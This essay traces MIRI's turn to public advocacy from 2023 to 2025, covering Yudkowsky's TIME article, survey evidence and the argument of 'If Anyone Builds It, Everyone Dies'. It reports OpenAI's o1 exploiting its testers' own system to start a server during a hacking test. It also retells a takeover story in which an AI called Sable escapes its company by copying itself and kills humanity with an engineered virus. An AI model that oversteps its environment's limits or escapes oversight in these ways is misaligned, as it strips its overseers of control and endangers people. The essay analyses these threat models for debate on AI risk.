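Readers focused on the airstrike. Futurism described Yudkowsky's solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was alarmed that a very prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. This commenter thought it was time to reject the habit of endorsing extreme acts whenever a quick cost-benefit calculation favours them. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders worried about people misreading him as telling individuals to bomb data centres.

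Yudkowsky added two clarifications to the article within two days. On 30 March he wrote that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that writers who propose them should be honest about the harm that force can do. He distinguished lawful force from what people usually mean by violence, and warned that calling his proposal violent might encourage actual terrorism. On 31 March he denied having proposed a nuclear attack. He meant that allies should be prepared to bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said they should announce this well in advance, because unclear threats had led to both world wars.

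In the second clarification, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his policy, and continued: "I expect that we all die." The article itself had made only a conditional claim, that everyone dies if somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present circumstances. The later forecast takes into account what he expected governments to do, so it supports the view that the figures of 99 and 99.5 percent, which journalists later reported, were unconditional, at least in 2023.

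The argument over enforcement continued after the clarifications. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent for attacking a country that had not signed. A commenter replied that no treaty had authorised that strike and that it broke international law. The world had also limited the spread of nuclear weapons without a treaty to bomb anyone who built a reactor.

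Another critic on the forum asked what would happen if a nuclear-armed country refused to join and ignored the threat. The risk of nuclear war would rise, and the data centre would still be there unless the allies carried out the threat. This critic also suspected that a world worried enough to risk nuclear war over AI might not need threats. The objection is strongest for a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger, since they would see the threat as aggression. Yudkowsky answered that a coalition that does believe in the danger would have to strike anyway, so it should say so in advance.

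*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* opposed the moratorium on different grounds. It argued that alignment research had already been through something like a pause, in the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and had done badly. Researchers had no general system to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, with MIRI at the forefront. MIRI's own verdict on its research lends weight to this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, would not use a halt mainly for ordinary alignment research. They think people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

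A manager on MIRI's communications team, who had helped edit the draft before she joined, later called the wording about airstrikes a mistake. She and her colleagues had not anticipated how people would take it, and would otherwise have made the meaning clearer. Yudkowsky still holds the same basic position. A later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, proposes putting the specialised chips for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. It openly calls this an invocation of force, but one meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

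### The TED talk

Yudkowsky also gave a ten-minute TED talk in 2023, "Will Superintelligent AI End the World?" According to a comment from MIRI's side, the talk, like the TIME article, presented alignment as an unsolved problem without going into how hard he thinks it is. The TED page's further reading included the TIME article and "AGI Ruin", which lists 43 reasons for his pessimism.

At least one viewer, Coffey, passed the message on, telling her newsletter's readers in *AI Endgame*, "If you want to save your family, you need to watch this." New protest groups also formed in 2023, some to demand a similar halt.

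### Why MIRI changed its mind

MIRI later gave three reasons for turning to the public. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Second, those staff now found it more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying system with few or no further advances in method. Third, ordinary people and policymakers had reacted better than MIRI had feared to the Bankless interview and the TIME article, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

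The third reason was that eminent scientists had spoken up. MIRI thought the public warnings of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had been pivotal. It gave similar weight to a one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

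These warnings are another possible explanation for any later change in public opinion. A voter who became worried about extinction in the summer of 2023 may never have heard of Yudkowsky, and had good reason to take two of the world's most cited computer scientists seriously. ChatGPT could also have changed opinion, since it gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable AI. Signing the statement did not mean endorsing anything like the founders' estimates, because it gave no probability, and someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 99 percent.

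The attention may have had little effect on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) judges the statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to extinction, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings affected the public as campaigners wanted. It concludes that talking directly about the most severe risks is unlikely to build the civil movement that it thinks regulation requires. Many Americans were also uneasy before the statement came out. The press release cited a poll in which 61 percent believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

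### What surveys measured

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risks by informing the public, ran the most direct test of the TIME article. It used a method it had developed in an earlier paper, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, with American and Dutch participants. Participants filled out an online form before and after reading or watching a media item. They ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, and the researchers counted an item as effective if people ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Women and people with a bachelor's degree responded more strongly. The share of participants who endorsed military involvement in AI development did not grow.

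In *AI X-risk in the News*, the Observatory tested how media items from the spring of 2023 affected awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Yudkowsky's article raised awareness by 48 percent, the same as items from CNN and CNBC. An item from The Economist raised it by 52 percent, and Fox News items by around 30 percent. These figures appear to be the shares of participants who added AI to their list of possible causes or moved it up. The Observatory suspected that trust in the outlet explained some of the differences, so it also asked participants whether they trusted the outlet.

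The result shows that the article could put AI on readers' lists of dangers, at least for a few minutes. It is weak evidence of how probable they thought extinction was, because someone can move AI from fifth place to second and still think everything on the list is unlikely. Everyone in the earlier study saw the item, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers change simply because they answer the same question twice. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Still, Yudkowsky's article did no better than two ordinary news items, so the test gives no sign that his more extreme message was more persuasive or that it put people off.

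The Observatory has also tracked how many Americans are aware of the risk. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports awareness of 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, and 24 percent in its latest survey, which had 300 respondents. It calls the method rough because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously.

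If the earlier samples were about the same size, the rise over the winter of 2022–23 is only just larger than chance would often produce. The Bankless interview and the TIME article came out that winter, but ChatGPT was also spreading, and GPT-4 and the open letter were released. The rise over the following year, which included the May statement, is well within the range expected from chance. Most of the growth in these figures came after April 2024, too late to attribute to the 2023 appeals alone.

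Specialists seem harder to persuade than the general public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short texts on AI safety. They mostly liked the texts, especially an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had any effect. Experts have usually heard the arguments before and may also know the counterarguments.

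### A new chief executive and the Senate forum

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon had become its chief executive. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky chaired the board. The founders kept their influence. A LessWrong reviewer of the TIME article quoted an acknowledgement from that time that, in practice, Yudkowsky's views weighed heavily in MIRI's direction.

MIRI was still working out its role in politics. US law limits how much of its budget a charity of MIRI's type can spend on influencing legislation, and staff time counts towards the limit. Bourgon and Yudkowsky each spent part of their time on policy, and MIRI advised allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy. But the communications manager thought MIRI was unlikely to create a whole policy division, and a colleague doubted that dealing directly with policymakers should be a main focus, since it was well outside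 MIRI's expertise.

Bourgon nevertheless took part that autumn in one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of bipartisan meetings between senators and invited guests. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened the session by asking those present for their probability that AI could lead to a doomsday scenario. He used the term "p(doom)", which is slang from a small community and which Yudkowsky himself dislikes. Senators and their staff took notes. MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. As MIRI reports it, Schumer's question did not specify a time period or any conditions, so the guests' answers may not have been comparable.

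In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement dated 29 November, Bourgon (2023) wrote that present systems posed no existential threat, but that building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment would most likely result in human extinction. He quoted Hinton twice in support, once on how rarely less intelligent things control more intelligent ones and once on how little anyone understands the networks that training produces. He gave no percentage and did not quote Yudkowsky.

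Bourgon proposed measures that Congress could start on at once, including a new office to license the most advanced AI development, compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, and a registry of advanced chips. He also wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI, or allow anyone else to, until scientists agreed that it was safe. Its members would keep frontier hardware in a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, as Yudkowsky had demanded in March. Bourgon proposed export controls to deny chips to countries outside the coalition, and did not mention airstrikes.

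## 2024: the two strategy statements and the objections to them

On 5 January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, published the organisation's first strategy update since December 2020, when Soares had told supporters that its main research project had largely failed. Bourgon ranked policy and communications above research. In May Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, published a second statement, which explained how MIRI meant to persuade people. Both appeared on LessWrong, where readers who had followed MIRI for years disputed its estimates of extinction risk as well as its plans.

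### Why policy came before research

Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make enough progress in time to prevent extinction. It also thought governments had become more likely to act, because the events of 2023 had shifted the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without seeming extreme.

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was. Their median answer was nine, and the mean was 14.6, raised by one answer of 52. In a Twitter exchange that a reader reposted under MIRI's statement, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer expected this civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that people would have to become more intelligent first.

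Policy work still seemed to MIRI "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed worse. Its argument therefore needs only a comparison between two small chances. If, to use invented numbers, technical research had a 1 percent chance of preventing extinction and a campaign for a halt had a 3 percent chance, MIRI should campaign, even though it would expect to fail. Someone who gave research a 10 percent chance should favour research instead, even if they accepted everything Bourgon wrote about governments.

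MIRI's main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless users. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described this as putting the brakes on frontier AI for "a very long time". If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Bourgon thought the groundwork could become useful after a major AI disaster that did not cause extinction, when policymakers and voters might be more alarmed. Communications would support the policy work, and research would continue on a smaller scale.

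MIRI did not want a permanent ban, and Bourgon wrote that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. But regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume development. Soares had therefore proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on enhancing human intelligence or on whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). He thought these routes were much less risky and that success would be easier to recognize.

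Several readers doubted that a halt could end this way. One expected that raising intelligence by selecting embryos would take decades to generations, and saw no feasible way for gene editing to work sooner. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to add about 30 IQ points in embryos, though probably far fewer in adults. A third objected to emulation because whoever owns the server would have absolute power over the person running on it. If a halt can end safely only once people are smarter, and the first reader is right about how long that takes, MIRI would be asking governments to keep the agreement going for a generation or more.

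### Thiergart's dissent

Bourgon included a disagreement from inside MIRI in a footnote. Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's head of research, agreed that MIRI could contribute in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but she thought research was its greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and to hire more people for experimental work.

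MIRI was preparing to address the public in largely philosophical terms. Thiergart also wanted it to make technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI laboratories, because she thought such arguments were in shorter supply. She thought influencing the laboratories and building a scientific consensus were more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. For the next year or two, her priority was safety standards, particularly working out which measurements a regulator could use.

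Thiergart's proposal would have made deference less necessary, because a government scientist can repeat an experiment or test a proposed measurement. An argument about the motives of a machine that nobody has built is much harder to check, so the listener may end up judging the speaker instead. From the founders' point of view, the weakness of her approach is that experiments on present systems may reveal little about a superintelligence. She didn't dispute MIRI's estimate of the danger, at least in the footnote, so the two sides disagreed about persuasion but may have agreed about the odds.

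### Replies to the January statement

Some readers were pleased. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MIRI's statement had hoped for such a change for a while, but wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do work that called for quite different skills.

The most developed criticism came from Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011. At that time he favoured enhancing human intelligence first, while MIRI was confident that it could quickly solve alignment and build AGI. He now thought MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. What he had read did not convince him that anyone could be so certain this far ahead. Garfinkel had also cited the founders' past confidence as a reason to doubt their present estimate, but Wei Dai's example is more pointed because MIRI's earlier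 confidence was about solving alignment itself, which it was now very confident nobody would do in time.

Wei Dai himself put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50 percent, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds at about 50 percent too. If every failure of alignment leads to doom, the total is 75 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). His "doom" included the loss of most of the future's potential value, so the figure isn't comparable with an estimate of extinction alone. He thought these odds were more than enough to justify something like a pause. His position shows that people can support much of MIRI's policy, and give a high estimate of their own, while thinking that MIRI's confidence is unjustified.

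Wei Dai's practical worry was that if alignment research appeared to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Everyone else calling for a pause might also be "tainted by association". He pointed out that Yudkowsky himself believed civilisation could not tell real alignment work from bogus work. If so, policymakers could not tell whether Yudkowsky was right either, so Wei Dai asked why MIRI relied so heavily on the claim that alignment is hard. He preferred to emphasise that people are not wise enough for the power aligned AI would give them, and that AI could become dangerously persuasive.

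A commenter called orthonormal thought MIRI was right to report what it believed. If MIRI proved wrong about alignment, orthonormal argued, people should trust it less on other subjects and give more weight to the organisations that had been right. Someone from MIRI had drafted almost the same answer: "we just call 'em like we see 'em". This person wanted MIRI to argue directly about whether apparent progress was real, because the difficulty of alignment was its actual reason for wanting a halt. That position is honest and accepts the damage to MIRI's own reputation, but it doesn't address the damage to others, since a voter who stops believing MIRI may not check which campaigners made more careful claims.

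The same person from MIRI gave a better answer about what policymakers can verify. An official can find good evidence that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that most of the field's leaders see a serious chance that it won't be solved in time. An official would find it much harder to establish that a solution is probably generations away. MIRI could therefore emphasise the claims outsiders can check without hiding the stronger one.

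This is sensible, but the claims that outsiders can check are not enough to support the founders' estimate. Somebody could accept all of them and still put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, as many people in the field do. An official who knows only these facts and becomes nearly certain of extinction is relying partly on trust.

MIRI's staff held different views of how hard alignment is. The reply quoted an earlier post in which Soares said it was "flatly false" that he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He thought it resembled other scientific problems that people have solved, but that they would probably have to master it before they had much experience working with general intelligences. He was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he did not expect most people to see the need until it was too late. Yudkowsky's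 claim about 30 to 50 years sounds much harsher, so he and Soares may reach similar estimates for somewhat different reasons.

A reader called aysja rejected the first of Bourgon's two judgements, arguing that people might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. Aysja estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can look stuck until someone thinks about it differently. Physicists in the late nineteenth century, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they took for granted that absolute rest existed, and then Einstein dropped the assumption. If aysja's numbers are right, there have been fewer independent attempts at alignment than the failures so far suggest. Yudkowsky could reply that such a breakthrough is the sort of miracle he had said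 people should prepare for, and that nobody can plan when it will happen.

Aysja also worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would discourage people from trying. Another commenter said MIRI's decision to give up on solving the problem was probably bad for the community, because it had severely demoralised many motivated young people who might have solved it. This commenter saw only one benefit, that many people had stopped looking to Yudkowsky and MIRI for solutions. Someone replied that if the solutions really are out of reach, it is good to admit it, and that people should do what they think works and not trick others into attempting what they think doesn't. The person who replied also found MIRI's change demoralising, but meant to keep working.

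In another LessWrong discussion, someone from MIRI denied that it had ever given up and said it had only changed its mind about the best use of its time. This is a fair description of MIRI, but little comfort to a student who had hoped to do alignment research and heard the field's best-known organisation say that such research would almost certainly come too late.

Nobody in these exchanges counted how many people had left or stayed. There was one general claim and one first-person report, while other readers had written after "Death with Dignity" that Yudkowsky's pessimism motivated them. If the critic was right, the alignment researchers who believed the message most strongly would be the most likely to leave, so the average estimate of extinction risk among those who remained could fall even as the message spread.

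### The May strategy as a theory of persuasion

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), Duleba explained on 29 May how MIRI hoped to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI (2024) no longer wanted merely to shift the Overton window but to "shatter it".

Duleba feared that policymakers, who form coalitions by trading concessions, would compromise on any AI law until it was ineffective. She thought they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that "building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone, including their children". The word "misaligned" makes this claim easier to accept than the founders' usual one. Many people who put the risk at 5 percent would agree that a superintelligence with hostile or indifferent goals could kill everyone, but they doubt that developers will build one. A policymaker who accepts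 Duleba's sentence still has to decide how likely misalignment is, which is what the experts disagree about.

MIRI planned to reach three audiences. Policymakers and their staff came first, since they would write the laws. Some lacked the background to assess MIRI's claims, so it also wanted to reach the people who advise them, especially those with national security experience. It did not expect to convince a supermajority of recognised AI experts, and did not think it had to. The third audience was the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. Most of the material for all three groups would be introductory.

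Duleba did not want to abandon highly technical readers either. She described them as MIRI's biggest advocates, the people it had persuaded most deeply and the most likely to convince others. She also valued them because she thought only they could hold MIRI to a high standard. This roughly describes how the founders' views spread, from a small group that follows the argument to a larger group that hears it from them, though it doesn't show how much of the argument reaches the larger group.

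Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She rejected the advice, partly because other organisations already took that approach. She wrote that many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but expressed a weaker version of their views in public. She also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them and that only the full message could motivate such drastic action. MIRI accepted that, in the short term, some people might ignore it or stop inviting it.

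Outsiders can't check her claim about private agreement, since she named nobody. If it is true, some of the later growth in public alarm may have come from people revealing what they already thought, as Yudkowsky had suspected after "AGI Ruin". The strategy is also risky because, if bluntness puts policymakers off, MIRI might mistake their reaction for the short-term setback it had expected and carry on.

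Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that respond to the news. A newcomer might hear about the danger on a talk show, look up MIRI's website, and then follow its social media accounts for regular reminders. MIRI thought it had to start with the rock content, and was considering a new introductory website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out.

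Duleba also asked MIRI's existing supporters to talk to friends and family about the danger, find out what questions they had, and help them where they got stuck. She thought many people who knew about the danger had kept silent for years or discussed it only with other insiders. She also asked supporters to vote with the danger in mind, share MIRI's introductory material, and report how people responded to it.

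People might take a friend's or relative's word without checking it, so this request could create the deference cascades that Garfinkel had warned about. But Duleba told supporters to work through questions and didn't ask them to pass on a number. She admitted that it was hard to measure how well MIRI's channels worked. Supporters' stories would help MIRI improve its explanations, but they wouldn't show how many people had changed their minds, because supporters may report only the conversations that went well.

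### What MIRI left to others

MIRI chose not to organise protests, although some of its staff attended them as individuals. It thought organising them did not suit its strengths, and was glad that other groups were doing it.

MIRI also decided not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It supported others who built them, but thought that nobody could demonstrate the most worrying abilities until it was too late. The decision leaves MIRI with less evidence to offer sceptics, who might find a working example more convincing than an analogy.

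MIRI's third choice was not to try to increase Yudkowsky's "personal influence, fame, or reach; quite the opposite", because he already had more demands on his time and energy than he could meet. It wanted a wider range of people to speak for it and was willing to invest heavily in another spokesperson if it found the right one.

A commenter gave another reason to depend on him less. The commenter wrote that people largely and correctly regarded MIRI's beliefs as the product of one man, so MIRI would be more credible if it explained how far experts disagree and cited more of them. Someone familiar with the communications team's drafts replied that they did cite others, including experts with lower estimates, but regarded this as ordinary coalition-building and did not think MIRI should present itself as a neutral observer. Citing experts with lower estimates does give readers some protection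 against simply deferring. A reader who learns that two well-informed people put the chance of extinction at 10 and 90 percent has a reason to look at the arguments, or at least to doubt both numbers.

### Can anyone test the forecast?

Matthew Barnett wrote the first long objection to the May strategy, and he returned to the objection's main theme the following year as a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent if there was no global pause, whereas he put it below 20. He was prudent to say "several people", because two of the five MIRI researchers who answered the survey described earlier gave figures above 80 percent, though to a different question.

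Barnett complained that MIRI relied on analogies and informal arguments, and rarely made new predictions about events before the catastrophe. He summarized its case roughly like this. Somebody builds an AGI that acts as a single agent with its own long-term goals and can hide them. It rapidly becomes powerful enough to do almost anything. Training has failed to give it the goals its makers wanted, so it doesn't care about people, and it kills everyone. Barnett expected MIRI to object to details of this summary. But he argued that anyone with enough insight to be so confident of this outcome should be able to predict some earlier event that would let others test the theory.

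Defenders answered that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Climate scientists can predict something about the climate in 2100, although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Nobody knows when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but after an hour it almost certainly has. Another commenter pointed out that a climate forecast for 2100 normally comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

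Barnett accepted that some endpoints are predictable. Chemists, for instance, have strong evidence that a reaction will settle into a particular state. But he had seen no comparable argument that AGI leads to one outcome however people develop it. He was equally unimpressed by the comparison with a chess engine, which Yudkowsky also uses. It assumes that humanity and AI are two unified players in a contest only one can win, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone. These assumptions are among the main points in dispute, so the analogy helps only readers who already accept them.

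A user called TurnTrout argued from probability theory that if MIRI had grown more confident over the years, it must have seen something that was more likely if its theory was true. Seeing the opposite would have made it less confident, so the theory must have been testable all along. Someone replied that people can also learn by reasoning, as mathematicians do without observing anything. Another commenter listed what had made them more pessimistic, mainly the visible flaws in other people's hopes for alignment, and predicted on that basis that there would still be no clear theory of alignment. This prediction is testable but not very informative, because plenty of people who don't expect doom would make it too.

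TurnTrout also recalled that in 2022 Yudkowsky impatiently interrupted Quintin Pope's account of a research result, got it wrong, and showed no sign of noticing. Another user, gwern, thought one mistaken guess in a conversation was weak evidence about anyone's reasoning, which seems right. The longer list of failed forecasts that Garfinkel had compiled is better evidence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Barnett credited with making detailed AI forecasts, held views similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He put the chance of literal extinction below 50 percent and the chance of something comparably bad above 50 percent. He argued that it makes no sense to call one theory unfalsifiable without comparing it to its rivals. In his view, the doom theories and their rivals make the same predictions until it is basically too late, which is unfortunate for everybody but doesn't count against either side.

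To agree with MIRI, Barnett would have to move from a probability of 20 percent to 80 percent, or from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 4 to 1. That would take evidence 16 times as likely if MIRI is right as it is if he is right. If Kokotajlo is correct, nobody will see such evidence in time, and each side will have only its starting assumptions and arguments. Barnett started from the record of past technologies, which have not destroyed humanity. MIRI's defenders thought superintelligence was too different from those technologies for that record to be of much use. A newcomer without a strong view on this point can do little except decide whom to trust.

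Kokotajlo thought people could still judge whom to defer to by asking who makes specific predictions and offers bets. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual on this but not among the best, and believed that both he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Another critic complained that an attempt to agree a bet with Soares had come to nothing, and that Christiano's efforts to get Yudkowsky to bet had produced little more than a wager on when AI would solve a mathematics olympiad challenge. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, objected that this account did not seem honest. Bets on extinction are awkward because nobody could collect if it happened, so a useful bet has to concern an earlier event on which the two sides disagree.

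### Spending, staff and the remaining research

MIRI's turn to the public was inexpensive at first. In its end-of-year report, MIRI (2024) estimated that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024, near the bottom of its range for the previous five years ($5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020). It forecast spending of $6.5 to $7 million in 2025, depending mostly on hiring.

MIRI spent much of the year finding and training staff. Duleba wanted people who wrote very well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook, but few candidates met all three criteria. Once the team was larger, she hoped to hire good writers and teach them the outlook, which she thought was easier than teaching people who already shared it to write well. One recruit, who had been a teacher for nineteen years, most recently of high school English, described the change in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job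 at MIRI)* and saw apathy as the main obstacle in both jobs.

MIRI also set up a technical governance team to study how governments could specify, monitor and enforce limits on AI. By the end of the year the team was preparing new papers. Its work partly met Thiergart's call for research in support of regulation, although MIRI now ranked public communication higher than she had wanted.

Alignment research continued on a much smaller scale. MIRI had kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size. In May it closed the Visible Thoughts Project, which it had announced in November 2021 to create training data that would make an AI model's inner workings more visible. Harlan (2024) wrote in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* that the leadership had considered the project a long shot but relatively promising. MIRI had offered more than $1 million, hoping to attract someone who could build an organisation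 around the project, because it lacked the managers to run many projects itself.

The end-of-year report also restated MIRI's forecast that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was "extremely likely" without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI thought its new case, "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it", was much simpler than the old one.

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund a public campaign, and it warned that it would have to change its plans drastically if they did not. It had planned its first formal fundraiser since 2019 but dropped the idea, because lower spending and a good year on the stock market had left it with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

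## 2025: the argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In May 2024 MIRI was considering a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares published one, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on 16 September 2025. In the first part they explain why they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, in the second they tell a fictional story of how it might happen, and in the third they discuss what people should do instead.

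The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. Adler's review quotes another line from the book: "We wish we were exaggerating."

MIRI's communications team helped Yudkowsky and Soares put together a large online supplement. They explain in its *Resources for Introduction* that the book is meant to cover the whole core argument, and the supplement is for people with a particular question or objection.

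### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their steps, but their case depends on five claims:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems by training them, and do not design how they think.
2. Training does not reliably fix what a system wants.
3. A superintelligence that wanted something else would take the resources people need.
4. It would win any conflict with humanity.
5. Humanity would not get a second attempt.

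The book's title is conditional, so its argument doesn't depend on whether anyone will build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect it to be built. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* they write that they know of nothing that would prevent a breakthrough tomorrow, but that it could also be a decade away, because predicting when it will happen is much harder than predicting that it will. In *The Problem*, MIRI explains why it doesn't expect progress to stop at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero took three days to learn, from scratch, to play the board game Go better than any human, and transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.

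The book starts from the premise that AI systems are grown by training. Developers understand gradient descent well, but they can't look at the billions of numbers it produces and see why a system acts as it does. The book's examples include a chatbot that threatened a New York Times reporter and another that called itself "MechaHitler". No programmer had written that behaviour, so there was no line of code to delete. Few AI researchers would dispute this premise. Some are trying to interpret the numbers, but progress is slow. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of the book by a MIRI alignment researcher called Max, cites a prediction market that gave a 21 percent chance that anyone would fully interpret GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by 2028.

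One premise of the book is that training produces AI systems with goals, and that these goals may not be the intended ones. To support the first part, the book tells a story about OpenAI's model o1, which cipher discusses in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*. In 2024, testers asked o1 to break into a series of servers and retrieve a hidden piece of text from each. One server had failed to start, which should have made its text impossible to retrieve. The model found a weakness in the testers' own system, started the server and got it to output the text. Training on many hard problems rewards persistence, which looks from the outside like wanting to succeed. But the testers had asked for hacking, so the story is better evidence that AI systems pursue goals than that they pursue the wrong ones.

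For the second half, the authors return to Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution and people's taste for sweet food. Someone who knew only what evolution selects for would hardly have predicted a market for sucralose, which people invented and which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Soares made a similar point about AI in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). He said that AI systems learn tendencies and do not follow instructions, so training on hundreds of millions of difficult problems gives them any habit that helps, including cheating and accumulating resources.

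Max accepts that developers have an advantage over evolution because they can foresee new situations and train for them, but he doubts they will foresee enough. He imagines a digital copy of a person that edits itself until it wants only to do accounting, and points out that almost none of a language model's training deals with how to treat such a being.

The book has a parable about bird-like aliens who care intensely about having the correct number of stones in their nests. Forty-one seems right to them, whereas people have no feelings about the matter. The aliens would be wrong to expect every intelligent species to share their concern, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to share human values. They argue that a superintelligence without those values would still have uses for land, energy and matter, and that people would die when it took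 them, even if it felt no hatred.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of horses, which people once fed and looked after because they needed them (Dineen 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*). An earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, concedes that there are still plenty of horses, because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that felt the same about people would spare them, but according to the essay, nobody knows how to build one.

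**Who would win.** The book repeats the chess engine example that Yudkowsky had used on Bankless and adds one about an Aztec watching the first Spanish ships arrive. He can see that the ships are large, but he can't guess that the strangers carry weapons that kill at a distance. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similar advantages that people can't list beforehand.

Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they will get no second attempt once AI is strong enough to prevent people from correcting it. They compare this to other fields where failure is hard to undo, such as space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, and nuclear reactors, where a small error can grow faster than the operators can react. Christiano had already answered that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems first. Another possible reply is that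 the dangerous moment may keep moving further off as long as safeguards keep up with AI, because a system that could overpower today's defences might fail against the ones in place when it arrives.

### What the takeover story does

The book tells a story about an AI called Sable, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video with its own version. A company called Galvanic runs Sable on a huge number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants outside the company's control. It escapes by copying itself, gets money, finds human helpers and eventually releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. Society gives AI more computing power to search for cures, and robots replace lost workers. When Sable no longer needs people, it makes itself far more intelligent and uses the Earth for its own purposes,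 and everyone left dies.

The story makes it easier to believe that a superintelligence would win. Many people find it hard to see how software could hurt anyone who can unplug it, and Sable does so using things that already exist, such as money, hired help and laboratories. But the story can't show how probable a takeover is, since each detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. The authors do not offer Sable as a forecast, and in *Are you just pessimistic?* they write that nobody can predict the future by weighing gloomy tales against happy ones. By their own standard, the story should not much change the estimate a reader formed from the arguments, unless that reader had thought a takeover physically impossible.

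### Where near-certainty enters

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI are more confident about some steps than others. *The Problem* makes six claims because it separates the claim that a superintelligence would have goals from the claim that those goals would be the wrong ones.

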